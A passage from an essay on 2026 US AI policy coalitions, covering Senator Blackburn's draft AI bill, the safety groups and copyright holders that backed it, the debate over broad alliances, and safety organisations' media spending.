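Blackburn's own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, offered something to both artists and safety advocates. She released a draft of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill would establish that copying protected works without permission to train AI is not fair use. Copyright owners could subpoena training records. A new Department of Energy programme would evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that developers of the riskiest systems would have to adopt protocols against catastrophe and report to the Department of Homeland Security.

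The fair use clause covers text as well as pictures, so it is very close to the consent rule that the LessWrong proposal needed. In April, Blackburn published a list of the bill's supporters that included four groups concerned with advanced AI: Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. It also included the Authors Guild, the Copyright Alliance, the record industry's trade body and a society that collects fees for illustrators and photographers. The safety groups were now using some of their influence to support a bill with a consent rule.

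The four safety groups' statements suggest that the consent rule was not why they supported the bill. In Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), the AI Policy Network praises the testing programme, Encode praises the attention to national security, and the other two praise the provisions on accountability, families and workers. None of the four mentions copyright, and the rights holders do not mention loss of control. Each side apparently accepted the other's clauses to get its own. Still, the safety groups could have stayed silent if they had thought, as Barnett did, that limits on data might do harm.

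The draft has not become law. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee at the time, and most of the bills she had combined had not received committee votes, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). She said she was putting the White House's agenda into law, but the White House takes the opposite view on training and fair use, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* points out.

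A bill that combines several causes can also unite their opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attacks both the fair use clause and a provision requiring the Department of Energy to study nationalisation in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Someone who cared only about extinction would have had to accept much else in the draft, including an end to the legal protection of websites that host users' posts and mandatory audits for bias against conservatives.

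### The 2026 argument over broad coalitions

By spring 2026, safety advocates were openly arguing about how many allies they wanted. A March protest against the AI race had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer argued that the movement needed many more people, and cited a poll in which extinction risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued there that safety advocates could never match the industry's money and influence unless they allied with groups with power of their own. He believed that worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres all stemmed from a few unaccountable billionaires and executives.

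Anton Leicht, who had earlier warned donors against a mass movement, made the main objection. He feared that AI safety would turn into an "omnicause", a bundle of many causes, and that legislators would then drop the part about existential risk. Blackburn's draft lends this some support, since the testing programme was a small part of a long text. McCoy replied that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever took part would shape the result.

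In a LessWrong discussion about protests, one participant reported that most safety advocates they had talked to wanted to use other worries about AI as a "force multiplier" for policies both groups supported. Another doubted this and worried about "conflationary alliances", in which people unite around a word they understand differently. "Consent" could easily become such a word. Artists use it to mean that a developer must ask before using their work, while the superintelligence statement requires the public to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A developer could meet the first condition by licensing every picture it trained on, without meeting the second.

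The campaigns since 2024 suggest that artists and safety advocates take less risk when they support a specific policy together than when they share a slogan. Conover could support SB 1047 without believing in a robot uprising, because the bill set out what developers would have to do. The artists who signed the superintelligence statement did not weaken its demand, because the organisers had written a short text that people could either sign or not. Leicht's fear applies more to alliances that negotiate a common programme, where each group has to decide what it will give up.

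### Support in the other direction

This evidence doesn't show whether safety groups would work for a consent rule on its own. The nearest test is AB 412, the Concept Art Association's disclosure bill in California. SAG-AFTRA, which had campaigned for SB 1047, is a co-sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's mid-2026 analysis lists more than 30 supporting organisations, including illustrators' and photographers' groups and the European Guild for AI Regulation, one of the groups Ellen had wanted to help. Neither that list nor the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's 2025 list includes any of the three sponsors of SB 1047 or any other group that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

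Adding a name to the list of AB 412's supporters takes little effort, and disclosure is the artists' demand that fits most easily with what safety advocates want from AI companies. Safety groups may still have had good reasons to stay off the list. They have small staffs, perhaps nobody asked them, and the bill wouldn't stop a developer from training on anything. Two signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration that work on technology policy more broadly, the Transparency Coalition and TechEquity, did support the bill.

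Safety groups did spend money on creative people, but to spread their own message. The Future of Life Institute offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that illustrated its ideas. It also runs a programme that has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month according to its application form, the Inquirer reports. ControlAI paid established YouTubers to cover AI safety. The videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow*, although Green leans toward thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

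The institute spent $100,000 a month on its programme, which would have covered all the lawsuits and legal research on Ellen's list in a little over two months. The money went to publicity for the safety advocates' own message, which an online video can provide much faster than a copyright case.
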